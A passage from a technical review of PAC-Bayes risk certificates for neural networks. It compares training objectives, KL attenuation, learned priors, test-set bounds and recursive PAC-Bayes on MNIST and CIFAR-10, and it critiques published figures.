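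Another weakness is the estimate of K. K depends on the true distribution, but Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the training examples and ten random networks, without accounting for sampling error. Averages of exponentials are hard to estimate because rare large values dominate them, so they advise against γ above 10 or 20.

The proof also has a gap. For one network, the exponential moment over n independent examples is the nth power of the moment for a single example. The proof needs a limit on the average of these nth powers over the prior, but the condition on K limits only the average for a single example. This is not enough, because the average of an nth power can be larger than the nth power of the average. Suppose half the networks under the prior have a single-example moment of 1.01 and half 1.03. With 50,000 examples, the average of the nth powers exceeds the assumed limit by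 a factor of about e^487, which at γ = 0.5 adds about 0.02 to the bound. The error is small if all networks drawn from the prior behave alike, but could be large otherwise. Requiring K to satisfy the condition for every network separately would close the gap, but such a K could be much larger, or infinite when the weights are Gaussian.

Data augmentation weakens the link further. Flipped and cropped copies of an image are not independent examples, so no sample size n is correct. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues set n to the augmented count, 128 times the real one, and ResNet18 reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as Adam and 0.9 points below SGD. That choice divides the weight on the divergence by 128, which may be sensible regularisation but cannot support a certificate.

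Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes*, moved further from the theorem and say that they do not aim for tight guarantees. They train agents that control simulated robots and receive little or no reward until they have made real progress. Their posterior is a set of ten critics, which are networks that predict the future reward of an action. They build the prior from slowly updated copies of the same critics, so it depends on the data. A set of ten fixed networks has an infinite divergence from any smooth prior, so they substitute a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. They drop the terms that do not depend on the posterior, and λ disappears from the final loss. This loss trains the critics towards the observed rewards and a shared target, and includes a term that keeps them from all agreeing too soon.

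The resulting training method was useful when rewards were delayed. On a simulated four-legged robot that earned a reward for moving forward only after covering a set distance, it scored 4,513, against 2,051 for the best competing method. Each score is the mean of the middle half of ten runs. On a simulated humanoid with a delayed reward, it scored 690, and no competitor exceeded 6. With frequent rewards for the humanoid, however, it scored 2,372 and the best competitor scored 5,144.

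Catoni-type objectives remain uncommon. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives its new training objective from Maurer's kl bound and notes that most recent PAC-Bayes work builds on the same bound. Using the kl bound instead of Catoni's loses little, because Catoni's bound with the best λ becomes the kl bound. Catoni's form has a practical advantage mainly for posteriors whose divergence has no exact formula.

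## PAC-Bayes with Backprop and its three training objectives

The kl bound limits the risk only implicitly, so the limit has to be found by numerical search. Replacing the binary kl with a simpler lower bound and solving for the risk gives an explicit formula that is easy to differentiate. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári (2019) trained networks on two such formulas, f_quad and f_lambda. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (journal version 2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata, Shawe-Taylor and Szepesvári compared them with f_classic, which is essentially Dziugaite and Roy's square-root objective.

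### From the kl bound to the objectives

Write r for r(Q), R for R(Q) and b for (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. The kl bound then says that kl(r‖R) ≤ b. The derivative of kl(r‖x) with respect to x is (x − r)/(x(1 − x)), so for r below R

kl(r‖R) = ∫ (x − r) / (x(1 − x)) dx, with x running from r to R.

The two relaxations differ only in how they simplify the denominator. Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(R − r)², which is Pinsker's inequality. Since x(1 − x) is also at most x, and x is at most R, the integral is at least (R − r)²/(2R), which is the refined Pinsker inequality. When R is below 1/4, 1/(2R) exceeds 2, so the refined inequality gives a larger lower bound on the integral and therefore a tighter bound on R.

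Pinsker's inequality gives the objective

f_classic = r + √(b/2).

The refined inequality gives R − r ≤ √(2bR), with the unknown risk on both sides. This is a quadratic inequality in √R, namely (√R)² − √(2b)·√R − r ≤ 0, so √R cannot exceed the larger root, √(r + b/2) + √(b/2). Squaring gives

f_quad = ( √(r + b/2) + √(b/2) )².

The third objective treats the same inequality differently. For any λ > 0, the product √(2bR) is at most λR/2 + b/λ, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Collecting the terms in R and dividing by 1 − λ/2, which is positive when λ is below 2, gives

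f_lambda = r/(1 − λ/2) + b/(λ(1 − λ/2)), for 0 < λ < 2.

This is the PAC-Bayes-λ bound. *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (Thiemann, Igel and colleagues, 2016) proves that it holds simultaneously for every Q and every λ in the range, so λ can depend on the data without a further correction, as in the version of Catoni's bound that holds for every λ. Here λ corresponds to λ/n in Catoni's bound. The formula is the one Huang and colleagues called Catoni's, with λ = 1/β and an added ln(2√n) that allows λ to be chosen freely.

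In the running example (60,000 examples, an empirical error of 2%, a KL divergence of 1,000 and δ = 0.05), f_classic is 11.2%, f_quad is 6.8% and kl inversion gives 5.7%. At an empirical error of 40%, f_classic is smaller than f_quad, at 49.2% against 53.4%. The two are equal exactly when both are 25%. With no training mistakes, f_quad equals 2b, about twice the bound from kl inversion, so it is still looser than kl inversion at small errors.

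For fixed Q, the best λ is

λ = 2 / ( √(2r/b + 1) + 1 ),

which is always below 1. Putting it back into f_lambda gives f_quad. As bounds, then, the two are the same once λ has its best value, and any difference between networks trained on them must come from the path that training takes.

Thiemann and colleagues minimised their bound by alternating between two exact steps, each of which lowers the bound. They set Q to the Gibbs posterior for the current λ, then set λ by the formula above. The bound is not convex in Q and λ together, so the procedure could stop at a poor local minimum, but they proved that it reaches the global minimum if the training errors do not vary too much under the Gibbs posterior. They applied it to finite collections of small support vector machines, for which the Gibbs posterior is easy to compute. In every experiment the bound had a single minimum, even where the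 conditions for their proof failed. None of this carries over to a neural network with Gaussian weights, for which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues started λ at 1 and updated both λ and Q by stochastic gradient descent.

### Cross-entropy for training, mistakes for the certificate

The theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1, and gradient descent needs a smooth one. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues met both needs by putting a floor under the probabilities. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the loss is

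−ln( max(p, p_min) ) / ln(1/p_min), with p_min = 10⁻⁵.

The probability floor caps the cross-entropy at ln(100,000), about 11.5, and dividing by that cap rescales it to a maximum of 1. Floors above 0.01 distorted the loss and made training worse.

With this loss, f_quad is a valid bound on the rescaled loss but not on the error rate. A network can misclassify a digit while giving the correct class a probability just under one half, and the rescaled loss is then only 0.06. Converting a bound on this loss into a bound on the error rate would therefore require multiplying it by 16.6, so any value above 6% would give a vacuous bound.

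Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore never use the objective's value as the certificate for the error rate. After training, they draw 150,000 networks from Q to get an upper bound on its empirical error rate, as Dziugaite and Roy did, and then invert the binary kl. The theorem holds for any posterior, however it was trained, so a poor surrogate can loosen the certificate but cannot invalidate it. Each certificate holds with probability at least 96.5%, the same as Dziugaite and Roy's.

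The rescaling also makes the KL term 11.5 times as heavy relative to the cross-entropy, against 2.3 times in Huang and colleagues' training.

### MNIST with an untrained prior

The experiments on all ten MNIST digits used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units (about 840,000 weights) and a convolutional network with four layers. The prior and posterior were Gaussian with independent weights, and the prior was centred at the random initialisation. The experiments used all 60,000 training images both for training and for computing the certificate. The f_bbb rows show results for Bayes by Backprop, a Bayesian method discussed below.

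| Network | Objective | Training error | Test error | KL(Q‖P) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | f_classic | 15.3% | 14.1% | 4,900 | 33.0% |
| Fully connected | f_quad | 9.5% | 9.2% | 8,300 | 31.6% |
| Fully connected | f_lambda | 7.4% | 7.3% | 11,100 | 32.8% |
| Fully connected | f_bbb | 2.4% | 2.9% | 41,100 | 55.2% |
| Convolutional | f_classic | 9.3% | 8.7% | 3,700 | 22.8% |
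| Convolutional | f_quad | 5.4% | 5.1% | 6,200 | 21.7% |
| Convolutional | f_lambda | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7,500 | 22.0% |
| Convolutional | f_bbb | 1.2% | 1.5% | 23,700 | 36.5% |

All errors are for the stochastic network. Ordinary training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, gave test errors of 1.5% and 0.9%. The certificates are guarantees obtained without held-out data, but under f_quad they are three to four times the test error, and the certified networks are several times less accurate than ordinary ones. Replacing the Gaussians with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, did not help consistently, and gave an f_quad certificate of 24.3% for the convolutional network.

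The 2019 preprint reported a much better certificate of 2.3%, with a test error of 1.4%, for a similar fully connected network that also had an untrained prior. The 2021 study got a far worse certificate with the same objective, and the later figure is the one to use. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* reports a still worse certificate of 42.5% from a rerun of f_quad on MNIST with an untrained prior. Huang and colleagues got lower certificates: 25.3% for two hidden layers with their best Gaussian posterior, and 10% to 13% for LeNet-5. The networks are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but Huang and colleagues' lighter rescaling of the cross-entropy and trained prior variance probably both helped.

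The three objectives differ in how heavily they penalize divergence. Define an objective's KL weight as the rate at which the training loss r must fall to offset an increase in KL(Q‖P)/n. This weight is 1/λ for f_lambda, ½(1 + √(1 + 2r/b)) for f_quad, and 1/(2√(2b)) for f_classic.

At the start of training the posterior equals the prior, so b is very small, while a network that guesses among ten digits has a rescaled loss of about 0.2. A small increase in KL/n then raises f_quad about 25 times as much as an equal increase in the loss does, and f_classic about 27 times as much. For f_lambda, with λ starting at 1, the two increases have the same effect. f_lambda probably fits the data better because this lets the weights move far from the prior early on, and the later updates of λ do not bring them all the way back. In the 2019 experiments λ fell from 1 to 0.5 and then rose to 0.75.

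For the fully connected network, f_lambda's training error is 2.1 points lower than f_quad's, but this does not offset its divergence, which is 2,800 units higher. By the formula for Catoni's best λ, an increase of 0.01 in divergence per example near f_quad's solution raises the kl certificate about as much as a 0.68-point increase in training error. The extra 2,800 units are 0.047 per example, so the training error would have had to fall by about 3.2 points to keep the certificate from rising.

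### Bayes by Backprop

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which trains a distribution over weights by variational Bayes. It works almost the same way as PAC-Bayes with Backprop, using independent Gaussian posteriors, reparametrised gradients and a KL penalty. On MNIST, networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units reached a test error of 1.32%, against 1.36% with dropout and 1.88% with plain stochastic gradient descent. The 1.32% result needed a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian for each weight, and with a single Gaussian prior the error was 2.04%. Bayes by Backprop used a validation set to choose its settings and produced no certificate.

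Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues wrote its objective as

f_bbb = r + η KL(Q‖P)/n.

Variational Bayes corresponds to η = 1 with the unscaled cross-entropy. Using a smaller η, known as KL attenuation, is a common way to improve accuracy. "PAC-Bayes with Backprop" traces it to Blundell and colleagues, although their 2015 paper describes a milder scheme. That scheme gives roughly half of the KL penalty to the first minibatch of each pass through the data, a quarter to the next and so on, but the shares still add up to the full penalty.

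In the MNIST table η is 0.1, the largest value on a grid that went down to 0.00001. This weights the KL divergence at most a tenth as heavily as f_quad does, so the posterior behaves much like an ordinary trained network with a little noise. It therefore predicts well, but in the fully connected case its KL divergence from the prior is 41,100. The certificate includes this divergence in full, whatever η was in training. With 60,000 examples, that gives a risk bound of 55%, even though only 2.4% of the training predictions are wrong. Smaller values of η gave much looser certificates, though in some cases lower test errors.

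### KL attenuation under the other objectives

The KL term can be down-weighted in any of the objectives. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues repeated the experiment on the convolutional network with the KL term multiplied by 0.0001 (the caption of their results table gives 0.001). Under f_quad, the test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, the KL divergence doubled to 13,000 and the certificate loosened from 21.7% to 28.2%. Under f_lambda, the test error fell from 4.0% to 2.2% and the certificate loosened from 22.0% to 32.4%. When the prior was trained on half of the images, down-weighting left the test error under f_quad at about 1% but loosened the certificate from 1.6% to 3.0%.

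Moderately down-weighting the divergence term can improve the certificate. In the fully connected network trained on f_quad, the error rate is about 3.4 times the rescaled cross-entropy (9.5% against 2.8%). The certificate gives divergence a weight of 0.68 relative to error. If error and cross-entropy move in proportion, this corresponds to a weight of about 0.20 relative to cross-entropy, but f_quad uses 1.09. The objective therefore overweights divergence about fivefold, mostly because of the rescaling, and a multiplier near 0.2 would correct this, at least near that solution. A multiplier of 0.0001 is far smaller than the correction requires.

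*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* argues that the choice of objective matters little once the multiplier on the KL term has its best value. The gradient of any of these objectives is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training loss and the KL term, so a multiplier on the KL term can in principle reproduce the weights of any other objective at a given solution. When García-Pérez and colleagues reran the experiments with objectives adjusted to target mistakes and a tuned KL weight, f_quad and two newer objectives all certified 31.5%. They object to choosing the multiplier by trial and error, as most earlier work had done, because an objective with the right gradient would not need a multiplier.

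### Choosing hyperparameters by certificate

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose training settings using the certificate instead of the usual validation set. For each objective, they ran a grid of settings and kept the run with the lowest certified error rate. The grid for an untrained prior combined seven values of the prior's standard deviation, from 0.005 to 0.1, with three learning rates and two momentum values. Ordinary training gave them no usable certificate, so they set aside 2,400 MNIST images for validation.

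This is valid with a small correction. The learning rate and momentum used for the posterior need no correction, and only settings that change the prior need a share of δ. Trying seven prior scales adds ln 7, or about 1.9, to a divergence in the thousands, which raises the 31.6% certificate by less than 0.01 percentage points. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not include the correction, but they note that even 42 million combinations would change little.

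To test whether the certificate ranks settings correctly, they trained more than 600 convolutional networks on a tenth of the MNIST training set, using learned priors and different settings. Runs with lower certificates on classification error had lower test errors, and the relationship was clearest among the most accurate networks. It was weaker for the single network at the mean of the posterior, which the certificate does not cover. A second experiment, which kept the settings fixed and varied the depth and width of fully connected networks, showed a similar trend. The certificate is less reliable for choosing between objectives, since f_bbb has the worst certificate but the best test error.

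The search, and not only the formula, contributed to the 31.6%, because selecting runs by certificate partly compensated for the overweighted KL term. For the fully connected network, f_quad would have a value of 0.24 at the posterior that f_classic found, compared with 0.33 at the posterior reported for f_quad. Both objectives had the same grid, so f_quad could almost certainly have reached a lower value, and the search passed over such runs because their certificates for classification error were worse. The 42.5% rerun fits this reading, since its posterior has a training error of 30% but an f_quad value of only about 0.20, if the probability floors were the same.

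### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers and about 6, 10 and 13 million weights. They centred the prior on weights from ordinary training on 50% or 70% of the images, because networks this deep give vacuous certificates with untrained priors, according to García-Pérez and colleagues. The remaining 25,000 or 15,000 images were used for the certificate.

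| Layers | Data for the prior | Prior's test error | f_classic: test error | f_classic: certificate | f_quad: test error | f_quad: certificate | f_lambda: test error | f_lambda: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 25.2% | 25.4% | 29.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| 9 | 70% | 21.7% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| 13 | 50% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 18.1% | 22.6% | 17.4% | 27.4% |
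| 13 | 70% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 17.6% | 15.7% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 21.8% |
| 15 | 50% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 16.2% | 27.1% |
| 15 | 70% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 18.1% | 14.4% | 21.2% |

The prior's test error is that of the single network at its centre. The certificates are far closer to the test errors than on MNIST with an untrained prior, mainly because the posterior hardly moves from the prior. For the 15-layer network with 70% of the data used to train the prior, training with f_classic ended with a KL(Q‖P)/n of 0.0003 and a test error about 0.1 percentage points lower than the prior's. In the same setting, Bayes by Backprop reached a test error of 14.1%, the same as ordinary training on almost all the data, but its certificate was 55.7%.

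In every row f_classic gives a tighter certificate than f_quad, the reverse of the MNIST result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a harder task, since Pinsker's inequality is tighter for risks above the 25% crossover. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the risks in the last four rows are well below 25%. The loss in the training objectives, the rescaled cross-entropy, is also below 0.1 in every row, so f_quad was always the tighter bound on the quantity being minimised.

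The KL penalty offers a better explanation. Under f_classic, the penalty per unit of KL grows without limit as b approaches zero. At the f_classic solution for the 15-layer network, it is about twice the penalty under f_quad at the same point. This keeps the posterior very close to the prior, which is the right choice here because the prior already fits well. Under f_quad the posterior moved further, to a KL(Q‖P)/n of 0.0028, which lowered the training error from 15.5% to 15.1% but raised the certificate by 1.4 points. The posterior moved furthest under f_lambda, which predicted best of the three, as on MNIST, but here also had the loosest certificates.

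The published CIFAR-10 certificates also look slightly too low. With 15,000 examples, δ = 0.025 and a training error of 15.48%, the kl bound gives 17.1% at the reported divergence, and 16.8% even at a divergence of zero, but the table lists 16.7%. The certificate for f_quad in the same row would rise by a similar amount, so the objectives would keep the same order. Correcting for hyperparameters also matters here because the divergence is so small. The settings that shape a learned prior, including its dropout rate, learning rate and momentum, make 210 combinations with the seven scales, and a union bound over them would raise the 17.1% to about 17.4%.

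## Learned priors and the comparison with a test set

The CIFAR-10 certificates relied on priors trained on at least half of the images. The theorem allows this as long as the examples used to train the prior are not used to compute the bound.

### How a prior can learn from data

The procedure in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* splits the n examples into n₁ for the prior and n₂ for the certificate. It trains an ordinary network on the n₁ examples, with dropout because the prior overfits easily, and centres a Gaussian prior on the resulting weights. The posterior starts as a copy of this prior and trains on all n examples. The certificate then uses the n₂ examples alone:

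kl( r₂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n₂/δ) ) / n₂,

where r₂(Q) is the error of the stochastic network on those n₂ examples.

This is valid because the n₂ examples play no part in choosing P. Once P has been trained on the n₁ examples, it is a fixed distribution and the n₂ examples are a fresh sample. The kl bound therefore fails with probability at most δ whatever the n₁ examples are, so its overall failure probability is also at most δ. The bound covers every Q, including one trained on all n examples.

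The n₁ examples cannot be included in r₂(Q) because the prior was fitted to them, but they can be used in the training objective, which does not itself have to be a valid bound.

Learning the prior on half of the data halves the denominator in the bound, so the divergence has to fall by more than half for the bound to improve. On MNIST it fell much further, from 8,300 to a few dozen for the fully connected network trained with f_quad.

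### The search for a better prior

In 2003 Langford and Blum asked which prior makes the bound smallest on average. For a training procedure that turns a sample S into a posterior Q(S), and a bound that is linear in the divergence, the answer is the average posterior P* = E[Q(S)], because

E[ KL(Q(S)‖P) ] = E[ KL(Q(S)‖P*) ] + KL(P*‖P).

Computing P* requires knowing the data distribution. In 2006 Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed using one part of the data to build the prior and the rest to compute the bound. According to *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the three had already observed that leaving the first part out of the bound is not always worthwhile.

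Dziugaite and Roy (2018) tried to avoid splitting the data. They trained the prior on the whole data set with Langevin dynamics, gradient descent with added random noise, and then trained the posterior on the same data. They relied on differential privacy, which means that an algorithm's output distribution hardly changes when one example does. A differentially private prior depends only weakly on the sample, and a correction term in the kl bound accounts for the dependence. Langevin dynamics is differentially private in the limit of infinite training, but they had no guarantee for a finite run. On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 600 units, the tightest bound was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%. A network with a test error of 6% had a bound of 65%.

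Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, returned to splitting the data and found a stronger reason for it. Even P*, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, can give a worse bound than a prior that has seen part of the sample. Write I(w; S) for the average divergence from the best data-free prior, and I(w; S | S₁) for the average divergence from the best prior that has seen the n₁ examples in S₁. The data-dependent prior gives the tighter linear bound, on average, exactly when

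I(w; S)/n − I(w; S | S₁)/n₂ ≥ 2(1 − β)B + ln(1/δ) (1/n₂ − 1/n).

β is the free constant of the linear bound, between 0 and 1, and B is the network's error on the n₂ remaining examples minus its error on all n. If S₁ is a random subset, B is zero. The last term is tiny for large samples, so the result depends on whether S₁ contains enough information about the final weights.

One example is a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 examples. Most of the input is noise, and the step size shrinks as 1/t, so the noise in the first few examples has an outsized influence on the weights. The bound exceeds 100% with P* but is about 15% with a prior learned from the first 24 examples.

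They then trained the fully connected 600-600 network on MNIST by minimising a bound. With the prior at the random initialisation, the test error was 11.6% and the bound was 30.3%. With a prior trained on 70% of the images, the test error was 2.2% and the bound was 3.1%. They could not reproduce the 2.3% bound reported in the 2019 PAC-Bayes with Backprop preprint, even after corresponding with its authors.

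In these experiments, the error and the bound both kept falling as the share of data used to learn the prior rose to about 90%. But Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) compared splits on six datasets in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* and concluded that the best share may depend on the dataset.

### MNIST certificates with a learned prior

*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* repeated its MNIST experiments with priors trained on half of the images. The networks at the centres of the priors had test errors of 2.0% (fully connected) and 1.0% (convolutional).

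| Network | Objective | Training error | Test error | KL(Q‖P)/n | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | f_classic | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.0001 | 2.8% |
| Fully connected | f_quad | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0010 | 2.8% |
| Fully connected | f_lambda | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.0054 | 3.5% |
| Fully connected | f_bbb | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0704 | 9.7% |
| Convolutional | f_classic | 1.4% | 1.2% | below 0.0001 | 1.7% |
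| Convolutional | f_quad | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.0001 | 1.6% |
| Convolutional | f_lambda | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.0010 | 1.9% |
| Convolutional | f_bbb | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.0398 | 5.4% |

With untrained priors, the f_quad certificates had been 31.6% and 21.7%.

The published certificates seem to use the wrong sample size. For f_quad they are 2.79% and 1.55% before rounding, and the kl bound gives both values, to within rounding, when the denominator is 60,000. With the 30,000 images that the prior had not seen, it gives about 2.9% and 1.6%. If the table's KL(Q‖P)/n also divides by 60,000, the correct values are nearer 3.2% and 1.7%. Using all 50,000 images in the same way would explain why the CIFAR-10 certificates looked too low. These corrections don't change the overall conclusions, but they matter when comparing certificates that differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

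### The same examples as a test set

In the convolutional network, the posterior is still close to the prior, with a divergence of about 3 and the same test error. The prior was trained without the other 30,000 images, so they could serve as an ordinary test set for it. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) raises this objection by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the learned prior, with no divergence term. Nearly all the strength of existing bounds with learned priors turned out to come from the prior.

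Suppose the convolutional network's prior misclassifies 1.27% of the 30,000 images, as the posterior does. The test-set bound in its kl form is the largest p with kl(0.0127‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/30,000, which is 1.45% at δ = 0.025. The PAC-Bayes bound gives 1.57% even if the posterior equals the prior, and 1.62% with a divergence of 3. The difference between 1.45% and 1.57% comes from the term ln(2√n₂), about 5.8, which allows Q to be chosen after seeing the examples. This term is the largest in the numerator here, though it was negligible next to a divergence in the thousands.

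In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) compared 14 published certificates that use learned priors with test-set bounds. The test-set bound was tighter in 13 cases. The exception was the Electricity dataset, where the certificate was 22.3% and the test-set bound was 22.9%. Their calculation slightly favors the test-set bound. They start from errors on the separate test set, which gives 1.20% for the convolutional network instead of 1.45%, and they assume more CIFAR-10 certification images than the experiments had. Correcting the image counts moves their CIFAR-10 numbers by less than 0.1 percentage points and does not change the order.

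Dziugaite and colleagues defend learned priors by stressing that a PAC-Bayes posterior learns from the entire sample, whereas a held-out set is not used to train the network it tests. The posterior can also improve on the prior, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues themselves give a simple example. Their prior puts equal weight on two networks, one that makes no mistakes on 500 examples and one that is wrong half the time. The prior's average error is 25%, but the linear form of Catoni's bound limits the Gibbs posterior's error to at most 6.2%.

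That example works because its prior is spread over networks of very different quality. A prior concentrated around one trained network gives the posterior much less to choose from. On MNIST, training with f_quad left the test error at the prior's level. On CIFAR-10, with half of the images used to train the prior, f_lambda improved the nine-layer network's test error by about two points. But the certificate for the improved posterior was 37.3%, while a test-set bound for the prior's central network would be about 25.9%, so stopping at the prior would have given a tighter guarantee.

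### Scarce data

The argument for using all the data is stronger when data are scarce. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) compares PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on four classification datasets. When data were scarce, holding some out for a test-set bound made the networks worse. Learning and certifying with PAC-Bayes avoided this problem, and the resulting certificates were competitive with common test-set bounds.

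If a learner has 30 examples and makes no mistakes, holding out 12 of them gives a test-set bound of 22% on its error at δ = 0.05. The kl bound on all 30 matches this only if the divergence of the posterior from the prior is at most about 2.1, which is roughly the divergence when the prior is uniform over eight networks and the posterior is concentrated on one of them. So to match the test-set bound, the PAC-Bayes learner needs a prior that is already close to the posterior.

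Foong and colleagues studied this question on one-dimensional classification tasks small enough that a computer could search for the best prior and the best form of the bound together, which no practitioner could do. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with test-set bounds of the Chernoff type, the kl form used above, but the sharpest test-set bounds were still better. They also proved a lower limit on what bounds of this general type can achieve on average, which reduces to the Chernoff test-set bound when the posterior equals the prior. A tighter PAC-Bayes bound of the same type might therefore recover the 0.12 points lost on the convolutional network, but it could at best match the test-set bound there.

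### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Splitting the data also wastes information, because the bound depends on n₂ but not on the number of examples used to learn the prior. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* compares this to a leaky pipeline, because the confidence gained so far is lost whenever a posterior becomes the next prior.

Wu and colleagues stop the leak by writing the risk of the posterior as

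R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γR(P) ] + γR(P), with γ between 0 and 1.

The learned prior P is a posterior relative to some data-free prior P₀, so the kl bound for R(P) can use every example, including those that trained P. The bracket needs a separate bound, with P as the prior and only the examples not used to train it. If Q and P make many of the same mistakes, these partly cancel, and the difference has a smaller variance than Q's error alone. To exploit this, Wu and colleagues note that the difference in loss on one example takes only four values (−γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1), rewrite it as a sum of binary variables, and apply the kl bound to each.

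The same step can then bound R(P), and so on back through a chain of priors. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues used eight blocks of data, growing from 469 to 30,000 images, with γ = 1/2 throughout. The certificate after each block was 61.2%, 42.1%, 33.6%, 26.7%, 21.7%, 18.5%, 16.6% and 15.8%.

| Method (MNIST) | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained prior | 33.5% | 45.7% |
| Prior trained on half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% |
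| The same, bounding the excess over a reference network | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| Recursive, two blocks | 13.9% | 32.1% |
| Recursive, eight blocks | 9.7% | 15.8% |

Wu and colleagues call the improvement over earlier methods significant, and within this table it is, but the comparison probably overstates it. The second row uses the same theorem and the same half-and-half split as the 2021 experiments, where a fully connected network reached a test error of 2.0% and a certificate of 2.8%. The difference between those results and the second row must therefore come mainly from how the networks were trained.

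A plain test set would also have done better here. The seventh network in the chain learned from the first 30,000 images and had a test error of 9.9%. If it did equally well on the last 30,000, a test-set bound would certify an error of at most about 10.4%. The recursion is looser because every step adds its own margin. In the last step the estimated excess was 5.0 points and the bound on it was 7.4, and half of each earlier margin carries over into the next step. The method may be more useful when data arrive in a stream and the blocks cannot be chosen, but Wu and colleagues leave that setting for later work.

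### Do these bounds explain generalisation?

A test-set bound certifies that a network generalises but does not explain why. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 certificate for binary MNIST was at least a candidate explanation, because its prior was chosen without using the images. The low risk it certified followed from the large region of good networks around the trained one.

With a learned prior, the bound constrains only the step from prior to posterior, and nearly all the learning happens before that step. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that a held-out bound is useless for understanding generalisation, but they think their own bound offers more insight. In their experiments, a run of SGD on the first 40% of the data predicted the final weights about as well as a run on the same 40% plus fresh data to complete the sample. Most of the variability in SGD thus seems to arise early in training. A bound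 built on this finding about the algorithm's stability could explain why the later part of training does not overfit, but it would leave open why the early part generalises.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that the difficulty extends beyond learned priors. Their theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior only through its training error and its divergence from the prior, as McAllester's and Catoni's do. For these bounds, the best guarantee that any posterior can reach depends only on the distribution of training error among networks drawn from the prior. In Catoni's case, this is because the bound's minimum over posteriors contains the free energy −(1/λ) ln E_P[e^{−λ r(w)}], which depends on each network only through its training error r(w). The architecture and the structure of the data matter only through their effect on that distribution.

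This explains why the larger network had the smaller divergence on CIFAR-10. Under f_quad, with half the images used to train the prior, the divergence per example was 0.0089 for the nine-layer network and 0.0053 for the 15-layer one, which has twice as many weights. The deeper network's prior already makes fewer mistakes, so shifting probability towards its better networks reduces the error less and stops sooner.

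It also places a requirement on the prior. Certifying an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples at 96.5% confidence with the linear form of Catoni's bound requires a prior that gives networks with less than 1% training error a probability of at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider this demanding. A prior that sorted the digits into 20 pure clusters and labelled each cluster at random would fall short of that probability by nine orders of magnitude.

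The number depends heavily on the linear form, however. With the kl bound, a posterior that makes no training mistakes can be certified at 1.5% even with a divergence of almost 900, so a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on networks that make no training mistakes is enough. Even a prior that labelled 100 pure clusters at random would give a certificate of 0.4%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds require less of the prior, but their qualitative point still holds. No such certificate is possible on data with random labels, so a prior that gives one on real data must already favour the kind of regularity that real data have, a preference the bound does not explain.

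Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, found an easily learned problem for which no prior guarantees a useful bound. The learner has to find the threshold on a line that separates two classes. A few hundred examples are enough for an error of 1%, yet for every algorithm that learns thresholds there is a distribution on which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large. Part of the reason is that if the line is divided into M intervals, any given prior assigns at least one of them a probability of at most 1/M. If the data require a threshold inside that interval, a posterior concentrated there has a divergence from the prior of at least ln M, and M can be any size.

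This has limited practical importance. A computer that stores thresholds as 64-bit numbers has at most 2⁶⁴ of them, and a uniform prior over these keeps the divergence to at most about 44. A learned prior also avoids the problem. One can fit the threshold on half of the examples, use it as both prior and posterior, and certify it on the other half, but the certificate is then a test-set bound.

In September 2026, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland added an argument from symmetry in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. The KL divergence does not change when the prior and posterior undergo the same invertible transformation, so a PAC-Bayes bound on the gap between training error and risk cannot favour one kind of function over another.

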